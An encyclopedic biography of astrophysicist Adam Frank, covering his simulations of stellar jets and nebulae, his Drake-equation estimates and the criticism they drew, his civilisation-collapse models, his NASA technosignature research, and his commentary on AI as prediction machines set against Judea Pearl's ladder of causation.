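# Adam Frank: astrophysicist, science writer and commentator on AI

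## Education, research on stars and early science writing, 1984 to 2015

Adam Frank (born 1962) is an American astrophysicist who holds the Helen F. and Fred H. Gowen chair in physics and astronomy at the University of Rochester. He built his scientific reputation on computer simulations of how stars form and how stars like the Sun die, and later turned to the question of life elsewhere in the universe, including the search for alien technology. He also writes and broadcasts often. His website's *About* page lists commentary for CNN and National Public Radio (NPR), and the Carl Sagan Medal for public communication, which the American Astronomical Society gave him in 2021.

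Frank came to the debate about AI as a commentator on science and culture. His degrees are in physics, and he does not build AI systems. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he discussed the nature of intelligence on Rochester's public radio station. WXXI News' *Astrophysicist Adam Frank on the nature of intelligence* (2023) quotes him on the early AI researchers who hoped to build machines that thought like people: "That is not what happened." By then he had been writing about AI, on and off, for more than eleven years. Readers now know him in this debate mainly for *The Blind Spot* (2024), which he wrote with two co-authors about science's neglect of human experience. Some of the book's themes appear in his writing before 2015, although in his first piece on AI he assumed much that he now disputes.

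Frank graduated in physics from the University of Colorado in 1984, according to its alumni note *Adam Frank*, and took his PhD in physics at the University of Washington in 1992. According to his University of Rochester faculty profile, *Adam Frank*, he then held research posts at Leiden University in the Netherlands and at the University of Minnesota. He won a Hubble Fellowship, a competitive award for young astronomers, in 1995. Rochester hired him as an assistant professor in 1996 and made him a full professor in 2004. He also has a post at the university's Laboratory for Laser Energetics, a fusion laboratory where researchers study the kind of hot, magnetised gas that interests him in space.

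### Jets from young stars, shells from old ones

A star forms when gravity pulls a clump of interstellar gas together. The clump turns slowly at first and faster as it shrinks, so much of the gas ends up in a spinning disk around the young star. This gas cannot fall into the star until it loses some of its spin. Astronomers also see narrow jets of gas leaving these systems at 100 to 1,000 kilometres per second. In *Jets and Outflows From Star to Cloud*, Frank, Ray and colleagues (2014) reviewed the evidence that most and perhaps all stars produce such jets as they form, and asked whether the jets are only a by-product of star formation or play a part in it.

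One argument for the second answer comes from simple bookkeeping. Magnetic field lines rooted in the disk carry some gas outward and force it to keep turning with the disk until it reaches a distance $r_A$ (the Alfvén radius), where the flow becomes too fast for the field to control. The spin that each kilogram carries grows with the square of that distance. If the gas set out from a distance $r_l$, and the jet removes all the spin that the infalling gas has to lose, then

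$$\frac{\text{gas thrown out}}{\text{gas taken in}} \approx \left(\frac{r_l}{r_A}\right)^2.$$

Young stars of low mass throw out roughly a tenth as much gas as they take in. That fits the formula if $r_A$ is about three times $r_l$, a reasonable value for a magnetic wind. Each kilogram in the jet can then carry away enough angular momentum for ten to fall onto the star. This agreement doesn't prove the formula, since different ways of measuring the outflow disagree by factors of three to ten. Astronomers also don't yet know where the jets start. Models put the launching point anywhere from a few solar radii from the star's centre to several times the Earth–Sun distance.

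The jet from HH 212, a very young star still buried in infalling gas, also supports the case for magnetism. It is about as narrow as the jets of older stars that have lost their surrounding gas, so the gas probably doesn't squeeze the jet. Frank and colleagues favoured a magnetic field anchored in the disk as the explanation.

Near the end of its life, a star of one to eight solar masses sheds its outer layers as a dense, slow wind of about 10 kilometres per second. Later, the remaining hot core blows a thin wind a hundred times faster. The fast wind catches up with the slow one and drives a shell of compressed gas through it, forming a glowing planetary nebula, which has nothing to do with planets despite its name. The shell should be a sphere if both winds blow evenly in all directions, but most planetary nebulae are not spheres. Jets like those of young stars are a leading possible explanation.

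In both settings the gas conducts electricity, so it drags the magnetic field along and the field pushes back. The equations for this, called magnetohydrodynamics, have exact solutions only in simple cases, and the flows develop over much longer than a human lifetime, so the research relies on supercomputers.

### How AstroBEAR works

Frank's group wrote its own code for the job. Cunningham, Frank and colleagues (2007), in *Simulating Magnetohydrodynamical Flow with Constrained Transport and Adaptive Mesh Refinement*, described the original version of AstroBEAR. The code divides space into cells and stores the average density, momentum, energy and magnetic field of the gas in each. At every time step it works out how much of each quantity crosses the faces between neighbouring cells. For mass, momentum or energy in one dimension the rule is

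$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \frac{\Delta t}{\Delta x}\left(F_{\text{left}} - F_{\text{right}}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the stored quantity, $F$ the flow through a face, $\Delta t$ the time step and $\Delta x$ the width of the cell. Whatever leaves one cell enters the next, so gas never vanishes by accident.

Magnetic field lines have no loose ends, a condition physicists write as $\nabla \cdot \mathbf{B} = 0$. In a simulation, small numerical errors break this condition and grow, and the gas starts to respond to forces that do not exist. AstroBEAR therefore stores the field on the faces of the cells and updates it from the electric field along their edges. Each edge belongs to two faces of a cell, and its two contributions to the total magnetic flux out of the cell cancel, so a field that starts without loose ends stays that way to within the computer's rounding error.

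A uniformly fine grid that could capture a shock front would waste most of the computing time on smooth gas far from the shock. With adaptive mesh refinement, the code starts from a coarse grid, estimates the error in each cell, and adds patches of smaller cells only where the error exceeds a limit the user has chosen. It redraws the patches as the flow moves. Smaller cells also need shorter time steps, so a patch with cells half as wide takes two steps for each coarse step. The code then averages the patch's results and passes them back to the coarse grid.

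*Efficient Parallelization for AMR MHD Multiphysics Calculations; Implementation in AstroBEAR* (Carroll-Nellenback, Shroyer and colleagues, 2011) used a test case that shows how much work is saved by refining only part of a grid. In a cube of 60 × 60 × 60 cells, or 216,000 in total, halving the cell width in one eighth of the volume splits 27,000 coarse cells into eight each, which adds 216,000 small cells. Each small cell takes two steps for every coarse step, so the work per coarse step triples, from 216,000 cell updates to 648,000. Halving the cell width everywhere would mean 1,728,000 cells at two steps each, or sixteen times the original work. With a second level of refinement on the same pattern, refining part of the volume takes 7 times the original work and refining all of it takes 256 times.

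The actual saving is smaller than this, because every patch needs a border of extra cells copied or computed from its surroundings. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that the code advanced cells in blocks of 60 × 60 × 60 about four times as efficiently as in blocks of 13 × 13 × 13. In version 2.0, they let each processor keep only its local part of the map of patches. The code then ran at more than 80 per cent efficiency on up to 12,288 processor cores.

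An earlier version had already produced a result on the shapes of nebulae. Surveys suggest that 70 to 90 per cent of the youngest nebulae have two lobes or a more complicated shape, while about 70 per cent of mature ones are elliptical and a tenth have two lobes. In *From Bipolar to Elliptical*, Huarte-Espinosa, Frank and colleagues (2011) tested whether a two-lobed nebula could become elliptical. They simulated a dying star's slow wind, fired a jet into it for about 100 years, and then switched on a fast wind that blew equally in all directions for some 10,000 years. The jet alone produced two lobes with a narrow waist, and the fast wind alone produced a sphere. When the wind followed the jet, hot gas inflated the lobes into an ellipse roughly twice as long as it was wide, and the nebula kept those proportions as it grew.

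So a nebula's shape can record a change in the star's behavior. But the team pointed out that if the slow wind started out thicker around the star's equator, the nebula took on a two-lobed, butterfly shape with or without a jet. Many young nebulae have dense, dusty waists, so more of the mature ones ought to be two-lobed than the surveys show. Perhaps the waists are too small to matter. The team also left magnetic fields out of the simulations, on the ground that fields shape the jet close to the star but not the nebula as a whole. *Models of the Mass-Ejection Histories of pre Planetary Nebulae, III* (2019), a later study with the same code, varied the field, along with the density, speed and opening angle of the outflow.

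Frank wrote about this work for the public while it was under way. In *Simulating The Cosmos With AstroBEAR*, Frank (2013) credited the code to years of work by graduate students, thanked taxpayers for the funding, and said other researchers could now use it. In a post about a student's simulation of star formation, Frank (2012) called space "a beautiful mess" that had led to the beautiful mess of human life.

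### Magazines and two books

By then he had been writing for general readers for well over a decade. He wrote for *Discover* from the 1990s, and also for *Astronomy*. In 1999 the Solar Physics Division of the American Astronomical Society gave him its prize for science writing. His *Discover* pieces covered stellar nurseries and, in 2008, alternatives to the standard account of the Big Bang.

In his first book, *The Constant Fire: Beyond the Science vs. Religion Debate* (2009), Frank argued that science and myth both grow out of the awe that people have long called sacred. He deliberately set aside the usual question of whether scientific findings refute religious doctrine. His claim is about motives and feeling, so it does not settle factual disputes, such as the one over the age of the Earth. A believer who takes scripture literally and an atheist who objects to literal readings could both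 reply that he had changed the subject.

*About Time* (2011) covers clocks and cosmology. Observatory's *Adam Frank*, a short profile, describes its thesis as a loop in which people's inventions and habits have allowed them to discover the nature of the universe, and those discoveries in turn shape daily life. For example, a society that runs its day by mechanical clocks may find it natural to picture the heavens as clockwork. Such parallels are suggestive but hard to test, because a theory may suit the habits of its time and still owe its success to the observations. Frank's later work kept the more modest point that scientists always start from within a culture and a life.

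### 13.7, later 13.8

Marcelo Gleiser shared that view. He is the Appleton Professor of Natural Philosophy at Dartmouth College, where he also teaches physics and astronomy (NPR, *Marcelo Gleiser*). In the autumn of 2009 he invited Frank there to talk about *The Constant Fire*. Gleiser (2018) recalls that he suggested a blog while the two were walking back from lunch and complaining that the public saw science as cold and cut off from culture.

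They took the idea to NPR and called it *13.7: Cosmos & Culture*, after the age of the universe in billions of years, as estimated at the time. The blog began on 16 December 2009, though some biographies of Frank date it to 2010. Gleiser gives the December date, and Frank's list of the first posts in NPR's *Happy Birthday '13.7 Cosmos And Culture'* (2012) includes five from that day, two of them his own. The other founding writers were K.C. Cole, Ursula Goodenough and Stuart Kauffman. The philosopher Alva Noë, Barbara J. King and Tania Lombrozo joined later. By the end of 2012 the blog was drawing millions of page views a year.

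The contributors wrote commentary rather than science news. *Adam Frank*, a list of his posts by the New York radio station WNYC, includes 2013 pieces on whether to walk or run in the rain and on the hunt for dark matter, as well as "The Power Of Science And The Danger Of Scientism" and "Can Science Explain Everything?" In the last of these, he asked whether science could completely describe reality, including consciousness. His 2015 posts on the list include "Can The Earth Be Conscious?" and "Why Aren't The Aliens Here Already?", and he later returned to both subjects as a researcher.

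The blog's run at NPR ended in April 2018 with a farewell post by Frank (2018) on science's poetry and its call to a higher purpose. In June he and Gleiser relaunched it at *Orbiter*, an online magazine about science and meaning. Gleiser and Frank changed its name from 13.7 to 13.8 in *A New Home for 13.7 . . . Make That 13.8*, because better measurements had raised the estimated age of the universe to 13.8 billion years. The project later moved again, to the website Big Think, where the founders retold its history in Big Think's *13.8*.

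### First writings on AI

Frank's earliest known piece on AI is an NPR commentary of 27 October 2011, published just after the death of John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who created the programming language Lisp and helped to found the field. In *Intelligent Design*, Frank (2011) asked what will happen "when our machines wake up". He described two futures familiar from films, one in which intelligent machines cure cancer and design starships, and another in which they try to wipe people out. He reported that some researchers doubted a conscious, hyper-intelligent machine would keep doing what people asked, while others expected to learn how to prevent trouble while building one. Frank thought nobody knew, and that machine intelligence might be so unlike the human kind that new forms of cooperation or conflict would follow. He was sure only that humanity would have to share the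 world with "our silicon children".

In 2011, Frank assumed that computers would eventually become conscious, as most popular writers on AI did, and offered no argument that they could. He was more careful in *When Robots Run* (Frank, 2015), a few lines accompanying a video. He wrote that the coming robots might not be "machines with a self", but that they would soon be agile enough to move safely among people.

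The public radio station WKMS carried Frank's substantial early piece, *Should You Leave Grandma With The Robot?* (6 October 2017). In it, he described a lecture by Rana el Kaliouby, then chief executive of Affectiva. The company's software tracked a user's facial muscles, inferred an emotion from them and adjusted the machine's response. Proposed uses included a companion robot for lonely old people and a television show that changed its plot to suit each viewer's mood.

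Frank admired the engineering but objected that software of this kind treats a facial state as if it were the emotion, when an emotion is something a person lives through. He argued that widely used technologies, such as iPhones and social media, change how people see themselves, so once billions of dollars depend on "emotion data", people may come to recognise only the part of emotion that a machine can record. He expected the biggest uses to be in sales and coercion, though he granted that the software could help children with autism to learn. He worried that the companion robots would give a society that "warehouses the elderly" an excuse not to look for a more humane answer. He did not address whether a lonely person might be better off with the robot in the meantime.

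His social claim does not depend on the philosophical one. A measure can displace what it measures even if the measure is accurate and even if machines might one day have feelings. Frank set machine consciousness aside at the start of the post because computers would soon be "effectively intelligent" in their dealings with people, whether or not they were conscious. He ended by saying that a flattening of human life scared him more than robot overlords did.

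## The search for other civilisations and its funding, from 2016

By 2015 Frank was working on the question of alien civilisations as a researcher as well as a blogger. His collaborator was Woodruff Sullivan, an astronomer at the University of Washington, and they started from the Drake equation. The astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961 to organise a meeting on interstellar communication. It estimates $N$, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way today:

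$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_p \, f_l \, f_i \, f_t \, L$$

$R_*$ is the number of stars born each year, $f_p$ the fraction of stars with planets, and $n_p$ the average number of planets per such star in the habitable zone, where water can be liquid. Life starts on a fraction $f_l$ of those planets, intelligence evolves on a fraction $f_i$ of those with life, and a fraction $f_t$ of the intelligent species develop advanced technology. $L$ is the number of years a technological civilisation lasts. Drake had a reasonable figure only for $R_*$. Astronomers have since found thousands of planets around other stars, which gives them reasonable figures for $f_p$ and $n_p$ as well, but the values from $f_l$ onwards are still guesswork.

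Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species in the Universe*, which the journal *Astrobiology* published in 2016, changed the question. They asked how many technological species have ever existed anywhere in the observable universe, whether or not they still do. The lifetime $L$ then drops out, and the other three unknowns can be multiplied into a single chance per planet, $f_{bt}$:

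$$A = N_{ast} \, f_{bt}$$

Here $A$ is the number of technological species that have ever existed, and $N_{ast}$ is the number of habitable-zone planets. Frank and Sullivan took 2 × 10²² stars and assumed that practically all of them have planets, with one habitable-zone planet for every five stars, which gives 4 × 10²¹ habitable-zone planets. For the universe to produce one technological species on average, the chance per habitable-zone planet has to be 1 in 4 × 10²¹, or 2.5 × 10⁻²². Frank usually rounds this to 10⁻²², one in 10 billion trillion, and calls it the "pessimism line". The same calculation for the Milky Way alone gives one in 60 billion.

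If each planet's chance is independent of the others, a universe with an average of one civilisation still has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. That hardly matters when the numbers span so many powers of ten, but the paper's headline figure is a bigger problem. To be cautious, Frank and Sullivan set $A$ at 0.01 instead of 1, which lowers the threshold to 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴, and concluded that humanity is not the only civilisation if the true chance is above roughly that level. But at 10⁻²³, which is above it, the average is only 0.04 civilisations, so the chance of even one is about 4 per cent. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2016), in *The New York Times claim about extraterrestrials was pulled out of thin air*, pointed out that the extra factor works against the caution it was probably meant to provide, and that Frank had gone back to 10⁻²² when he wrote for the newspaper.

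### "Yes, There Have Been Aliens"

Frank's essay of that title, published in *The New York Times* in June 2016, went well beyond the calculation. He wrote that other civilisations "almost certainly existed at some point in cosmic history", and that the pessimism needed to doubt it "borders on the irrational".

A week later, in *Fancy Math Can't Make Aliens Real* in *The Atlantic*, Andersen (2016) called this an extraordinary claim and objected to it. The pessimism line is a threshold, and its small size doesn't show whether the real probability is above or below it. Häggström made the same objection in more detail. He wrote that the chance per planet might be 0.9, 10⁻³⁰ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. It may be very hard for life to start, or for complex cells, sexual reproduction or large-brained animals that use tools to evolve. To rule out a tiny probability, Frank would have had to show that none of these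 steps is hard enough to make the probability that small, which he had not tried to do.

Frank conceded the main point in *Were There Aliens Before Us?* (2016), an essay carried by Jefferson Public Radio. He agreed that he should not have used the word "irrational" and that without more data one has to stay formally agnostic. He still thought the burden of proof lay with the pessimists, because life has had 10 billion trillion chances to arise in the universe.

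His best evidence was that estimates meant to be pessimistic still allowed for other civilisations. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter supposed that evolution has to pass ten very improbable steps to reach intelligence. He put the total probability at 10⁻²⁰, which he considered low enough to make humanity unique in the visible universe. By Frank's count, that probability allows for a hundred civilisations. Frank also tried giving life, intelligence and technology a one-in-a-million chance each, for a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸, which allows for 10,000 civilisations.

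This is a fair correction to Carter, but the second example also shows how weak the conclusion is. One more step with the same odds would bring the total to 10⁻²⁴ and reduce the expected number of civilisations from 10,000 to one hundredth. Nobody knows how many such steps there are. The number of planets is a real discovery, but it can't shift the burden of proof until someone can estimate the odds of a civilisation arising on one of them.

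Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, tried to get that estimate from humanity's existence. Most writers on the subject follow another argument of Carter's and regard this evidence as worthless, since any species that asks the question will find that its own planet produced life. Baak and Snoek reply that the evidence should be judged as it would have looked beforehand. Someone who sees a coin land heads many times in a row has learned something about the coin, even though the tosses are over. If a theory predicts an average of $n$ active civilisations in the observable universe, the chance of getting at least one is $1 - e^{-n}$. This falls below 5 per cent when $n$ is under 0.051, so they reject any theory that predicts a lower average. When they applied this limit to an earlier set of guesses for the factors in the Drake equation,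 the share of combinations that predict less than one civilisation in the observable universe dropped from 26 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

The limit alone doesn't make a second civilisation likely. With $n$ at 0.051, and given that humanity exists, the chance of a second one is between 2 and 3 per cent. The optimistic result comes from the guesses that the limit doesn't rule out, most of which predict many civilisations. A follower of Carter can also reject the first step because, unlike a coin landing tails, a universe without observers can't be observed.

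Frank has since put his view more modestly. In the University of Rochester's *Are aliens real?*, he says his "intuition" is that intelligent life has formed before, and adds that civilisations may be rare and short-lived.

### Civilisations that heat their planets

Häggström also pointed out that nobody has seen an intergalactic civilisation, although one could have started on any of some 10²² planets. He concluded that either technological species almost never arise, or almost none grow into something astronomers would notice. If Frank's intuition is right, the second explanation must account for most of the absence, and one possible reason is that civilisations damage their own planets.

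Frank, the ecologist Marina Alberti and the Earth scientist Axel Kleidon argued in *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (2017) that civilisations would commonly damage their planets. The laws of thermodynamics hold on every planet, so any species that uses a great deal of energy must disturb the one it lives on. Frank and his colleagues then used models to study whether the disturbance would be large enough to threaten the civilisation, which can't be worked out from thermodynamics alone.

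The first model, from 2018, followed a population, the resources it uses and the state of its planet, with average temperature as a convenient proxy for the planet's state. More energy lets the population grow, and a larger population uses more energy and changes the planet faster, until the changes start to kill people. The University of Rochester's *Alien apocalypse* describes four outcomes. In the mildest, the population switches early from a high-impact resource such as oil to a low-impact one such as sunlight, and both population and temperature level off. In a die-off, the population overshoots and then settles at a fraction of its peak. Frank asked readers to imagine losing seven of every ten people they knew. In the third outcome, the population never switches and collapses. In the fourth, it switches too late and can still collapse after things seem to level off for a while. Frank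 found this the most frightening outcome because a civilisation could do the right thing and still collapse.

The team based the model partly on Easter Island. In the version of its history they used, settlers arrived between 400 and 700 AD, the population reached 10,000 sometime between 1200 and 1500, and by the eighteenth century the islanders had used up their resources and only about 2,000 were left. Many archaeologists now doubt that the population collapsed before Europeans arrived. The equations do not depend on this history, but without it the model loses its best-known real example.

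In *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"* (2021), Savitch, Frank and colleagues replaced the general "state of the planet" with a simple climate model. (The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which humans have transformed the Earth.) Their civilisation burns fuel, so carbon dioxide rises in proportion to the population $N$. Technology rises with it and speeds up growth, until the population nears the planet's carrying capacity $N_{max}$, the most people it could feed. Warming raises the death rate by

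$$R_- = R_0\left(\frac{T - T_0}{\Delta T}\right)^2,$$

where $R_0$ is the growth rate before industry, $T - T_0$ is the warming so far and $\Delta T$ is the amount the civilisation can tolerate, which the team set at 5 degrees for humanity. Once only food limits growth, births and deaths balance at

$$N = \frac{N_{max}}{1 + \left(\frac{T - T_0}{\Delta T}\right)^2}.$$

Warming of 5 degrees would limit the population to half the number the planet could otherwise feed, and 10 degrees would limit it to a fifth.

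Savitch and colleagues started the model in 1820, with 1.29 billion people and 284 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and it closely matched the later rise in population and temperature. This is a weak test of the model because they had tuned the death rate and the emissions per person to produce the match. They then moved the planet closer to its star or further away and changed its initial carbon dioxide level. Over a large part of this range, warming stopped the population well short of the carrying capacity.

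This result follows partly from the 2021 model's assumptions. Nothing in the model removes carbon dioxide, and the civilisation never reacts to the warming, so the temperature climbs for as long as anyone is alive. The team left out any reaction on purpose because they wanted to know how easily a civilisation sets off such a crisis, not whether it can manage one. The 2018 model does let the civilisation change fuel, and the timing of that change determines the outcome. Together, the models support a warning that if a civilisation burns fuel, it can wreck its own prospects without malice or unusual stupidity. Nobody can use them to estimate how often this happens, because there is no second known civilisation to compare them with.

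Frank took the argument to general readers in *Light of the Stars* (2018), which won the Phi Beta Kappa Award for Science in 2019. According to the University of Rochester, the book argues that people can learn to survive climate change from the experience of other civilisations. So far, that experience has only been simulated on computers. Frank also wrote in *The Washington Post* that climate change is "the dire but unintended result of our species thriving", and hoped that people who saw it that way would argue less about guilt and change course sooner.

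If civilisations can be short-lived, one might have existed on Earth before ours. In *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), Frank and the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt asked whether geologists could detect it. They did not believe there had been such a civilisation, but wanted to know what an industrial society leaves in the rocks. They found that its traces would look much like those of natural events, such as past episodes of rapid warming, and proposed ways to distinguish an industrial cause from a natural one. A recent review, *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), cites two figures from their work. Objects or fossils from a civilisation more than 4 million years old would probably never turn up, and all of humanity's pollution so far would fit into a centimetre of sediment.

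### Planetary intelligence

*Earth as a Hybrid Planet* also sorted planets into five classes by how far life has changed them. It put the Earth between class IV, planets transformed by a rich biosphere, and class V, planets also transformed by a long-lived technological civilisation. In 2022 Frank developed this idea with the planetary scientist David Grinspoon and the physicist Sara Walker. They proposed that cognition can operate across a whole planet, and that living things and technology can together regulate the conditions they depend on.

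They described four stages. On a planet with an immature biosphere, life exists but has little effect on the air and oceans. In a mature biosphere, living things affect the whole planet and help keep it fit for life. An immature technosphere adds global industry, which draws on the biosphere and disrupts it. In a mature technosphere, a civilisation would run its technology so that both it and the biosphere could last. One test is whether a planet's systems use semantic information, meaning information about their surroundings that helps them continue to exist.

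The three place humanity in the immature technosphere stage. People have the instruments to see that they are changing the climate, but they have not yet acted together well enough to stop. Frank presented the idea to general readers in *The Atlantic* in February 2022. His website has this verdict on Earth: "Things aren't looking great for ours."

The danger in this scheme is that a species acquires the power to alter its planet before it learns to govern that power, and more technology alone will not close the gap. People have closed part of it at least once. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments limited the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and the concentrations of the worst ones have fallen. A sceptic could accept all of this and still ask what the word "intelligence" adds, since a treaty is made by many people who think and negotiate, and it is not obvious that the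 planet itself thinks.

### NASA money for technosignatures

One of the first studies from a NASA grant that Frank led later examined the same ozone-destroying gases. Such grants had been almost impossible to get. In an interview carried by Jefferson Public Radio (2018), Frank recalled that NASA had a project to search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) in the 1990s, but some members of Congress thought it a waste of taxpayers' money. Afterwards, researchers came to feel that NASA was not the place for such work. The agency kept looking for microbes, and in WHYY's *‘All or nothing’*, Frank complained that it had funded a search for "unintelligent life" for at least twenty years while refusing to consider a search for intelligent life.

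The search also faced a scientific obstacle, because for most of this time astronomers did not know which stars had planets worth watching. That had changed by 2018, when NASA held an invitation-only workshop in Houston on technosignatures, signs of technology detectable from afar. Frank attended, and according to the University of Rochester he compared the search so far to looking for dolphins in the ocean by checking a hot tub's worth of water.

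The grant came in 2020, and its announcement described it as NASA's first grant for technosignatures other than radio signals and its first for SETI in more than three decades (Cowing, 2020, *New Study to Search Universe for Signs of Technological Civilizations*). Frank was the lead investigator, working with Avi Loeb of Harvard, Jason Wright of Penn State, Manasvi Lingam of the Florida Institute of Technology and Jacob Haqq-Misra of the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science. Ravi Kopparapu of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center also collaborated.

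The money was for an online library for astronomers. Each entry was to list the wavelengths of light that would reveal a particular technology. The team began with solar panels and industrial pollution. Loeb's example for solar panels was Proxima b, which orbits the nearest star to the Sun and probably keeps one side in permanent daylight. Any inhabitants might cover the day side with panels to light and heat the dark side, and light reflected off the panels could show up in the planet's spectrum.

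In *Detectability of Chlorofluorocarbons in the Atmospheres of Habitable M-dwarf Planets* (2022), Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues, including Frank, chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as the pollutant to look for. On Earth, only industry makes these gases in large amounts, and two of the most common last about 55 and 140 years in the air. When a planet passes in front of its star, some starlight shines through the planet's atmosphere, where CFCs would absorb a little of the infrared light. The team simulated the climate of TRAPPIST-1e, a planet slightly smaller than Earth that orbits a small, cool star, and calculated what the James Webb Space Telescope would record.

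The telescope could detect CFCs at the Earth's present level after about 100 hours of such passages if its unavoidable noise is as low as 10 parts per million. At 50 parts per million, it could never detect them, even at five times the Earth's present level. TRAPPIST-1e crosses its star for about an hour every 6.1 days, so 100 hours of observations would take some 20 months even if the telescope missed no crossings. The team assumed that the planet has an atmosphere like the Earth's, with water vapour and carbon dioxide that absorb at some of the same wavelengths as CFCs.

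The result was still a change, because astronomers could previously hope to find only civilisations far more powerful than their own. But the Earth's CFC levels would be at least twice as high today if governments had not acted in 1987, so a search for CFCs favours civilisations that did not cut their pollution, and a mature technosphere might be much harder to see.

NASA later funded another team, at Penn State, to look for laser transmissions in near-infrared light. The university credits the 2018 workshop with helping to renew the agency's interest.

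Frank has tried to keep this research apart from the popular interest in UFOs. In *The New York Times* in May 2021, he argued that there are excellent reasons to search for alien life and equally good reasons not to treat UFO sightings as a discovery of it (quoted in the blog post *UFOs Are Not Aliens*). He joked that aliens able to cross interstellar space should know how to turn off their headlights if they wanted to hide. But he did want scientists to study the sightings properly. In *The Little Book of Aliens* (2023), he explained to general readers what astronomers know about extraterrestrial life and what they still need to find out. In 2024 he won the Berggruen Prize Essay Competition, according to the University of Rochester.

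Private money still pays for much of the search. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (Cowing, 2026) describes Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded programme that uses large radio telescopes around the world, as the most comprehensive search for technosignatures ever conducted. Astronomers have not yet confirmed a technosignature. Meanwhile, NASA's support has become less certain for researchers in general. *NASA Funding Delays Raise Alarms for Researchers* (Zhang, 2026) reported in October that grants NASA had already approved were facing extra reviews and delays, and that observers feared political reviews were being introduced behind the scenes.

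## AI becomes a public topic: prediction machines and the pause letter, 2018 to 2023

In September 2018, according to Frank's website, NBC News published his essay "AI Might Not Kill Us, But It Will Make Us Excruciatingly Boring". A blog reposted the text the following year as *AI Might Not Kill Humans* (Frank, 2019). The essay grew out of the same lecture on emotion-reading software as his 2017 commentary, but this time he took up the argument about the nature of consciousness that he had earlier declined to start. He now described AIs as unconscious machines, whereas his 2011 piece had called them "silicon children".

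Frank criticized the computational theory of mind, the view that a mind is software running on the brain. In this view, the brain processes inputs from the senses and produces actions. He thought many technologists hold it without having examined it, and he called it "a philosophical position, not a scientific truth". His main objection was that it leaves out the vividness of inner life, an argument he developed at length only later.

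Frank argued in the essay that if people are computers, then the only things that matter about them are those a machine can compute and so predict. He asked how well someone's last music purchase reveals their politics, and how likely last week's credit card spending makes them to respond to an advertisement for a Disney cruise. He argued that companies build machines around this picture of a person and release them, and that people then adjust to the machines, as they did to social media, and end up living in the "faulty vision" the machines' designers began with.

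Some of Frank's argument doesn't follow. A defender of the computational theory need not accept his claim that it leaves love and grief with no meaningful reality of their own. Heat is real even though it is the motion of molecules. The software's effect also doesn't depend on what its makers believe about the mind. An engineer who believes in immortal souls could write the same program for selling cruises, because the advertiser pays for the sale. Frank's examples work better as a complaint about what companies find profitable to predict, and commerce was a larger part of what he wrote five years later. He also argued in 2018 that a society has the right to reject some technologies before they become part of daily life, which matters for the pause letter.

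### Prediction and causes

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023, Frank published "What kind of intelligence is artificial intelligence?" at Big Think, which by then hosted 13.8. He argued that researchers had built prediction machines instead of the humanlike minds their predecessors had hoped for.

Frank argued that a machine-learning program finds statistical patterns in data and uses them to predict what comes next, while people also reason about what causes what. On this point he cited Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who worked out much of the modern mathematics of causation. He concluded that the machines associate one thing with another but do not reason, and that building more of them will never lead to general intelligence. He saw the danger in people coming to conform to whatever such machines can do, a conclusion he had reached by a different argument in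 the NBC essay.

Pearl describes a ladder with three rungs. On the lowest, association, one asks what an observation suggests about something else. On the second, intervention, one asks what would happen after a deliberate change. A barometer shows the difference. A low reading makes a storm more likely, but nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle down. In Pearl's notation, where $do$ marks a deliberate change,

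$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading}) > P(\text{storm}), \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading})) = P(\text{storm}).$$

A table of past readings and storms is not enough to tell these two quantities apart. One also needs to know that air pressure affects both the needle and the weather.

The third rung concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened if something had been different. Pearl's example is a firing squad in which two riflemen shoot whenever the captain signals, and either shot kills. The prisoner is dead, and the question is whether he would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. To answer it, one reasons back from the death to the captain's signal, changes only the first rifleman's action, and then works forward. The second rifleman still shoots, so the prisoner still dies.

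Pearl had proved that data from the lowest rung alone cannot answer questions on the higher ones, and in 2018 he placed all machine learning on that lowest rung. The proof would have supported Frank if Pearl had still held this view, but when Mackenzie (2023) asked him in September 2023, in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, whether his assessment had changed, Pearl said it had. He said the ladder's restrictions no longer held for programs trained on text, because people write down what they know about causes and the programs can pick it up. He had tried the firing squad problem on ChatGPT, which at first digressed and warned him that shooting people is dangerous, but after some prompting gave an answer he graded A+.

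Pearl did not think ChatGPT understood the case. He said it had no causal model of its own, so a user who moved on to a problem about inoculations with the same structure would have to prompt it from scratch. He also thought it was drawing resources away from "the correct way of doing AI". His criticism supports Frank's doubts about this route to AI, but not a general limit on machines, since Pearl could imagine a program that chose its own experiments and revised its own theories, and he expected such a program to become smarter than scientists.

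### "Never" after three years

The weak point in Frank's argument is the step from how a system learns to what it can do. A language model in its first stage of training adjusts its internal numbers to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the word (strictly, the fragment of a word) at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it after seeing the words before it. The quantity falls as the model's predictions improve. Nothing in the formula limits the kind of calculation the model may use to make them. Word frequencies are a good enough guide to the end of a cliché. They are a poor guide to the last line of a physics problem, where a model that can work out the answer will predict better than one that can't. Whether training actually produces that ability is a question about the finished system, and one has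 to test the system to find out.

Developers then also train models by reinforcement, rewarding successful attempts. Pearl conceded in the same interview that this training exposes a machine to interventions, and placed it at "level one and three-fourths". A program that trains by playing chess learns the results of its moves, but he thought it could infer nothing from them about a move it had never tried.

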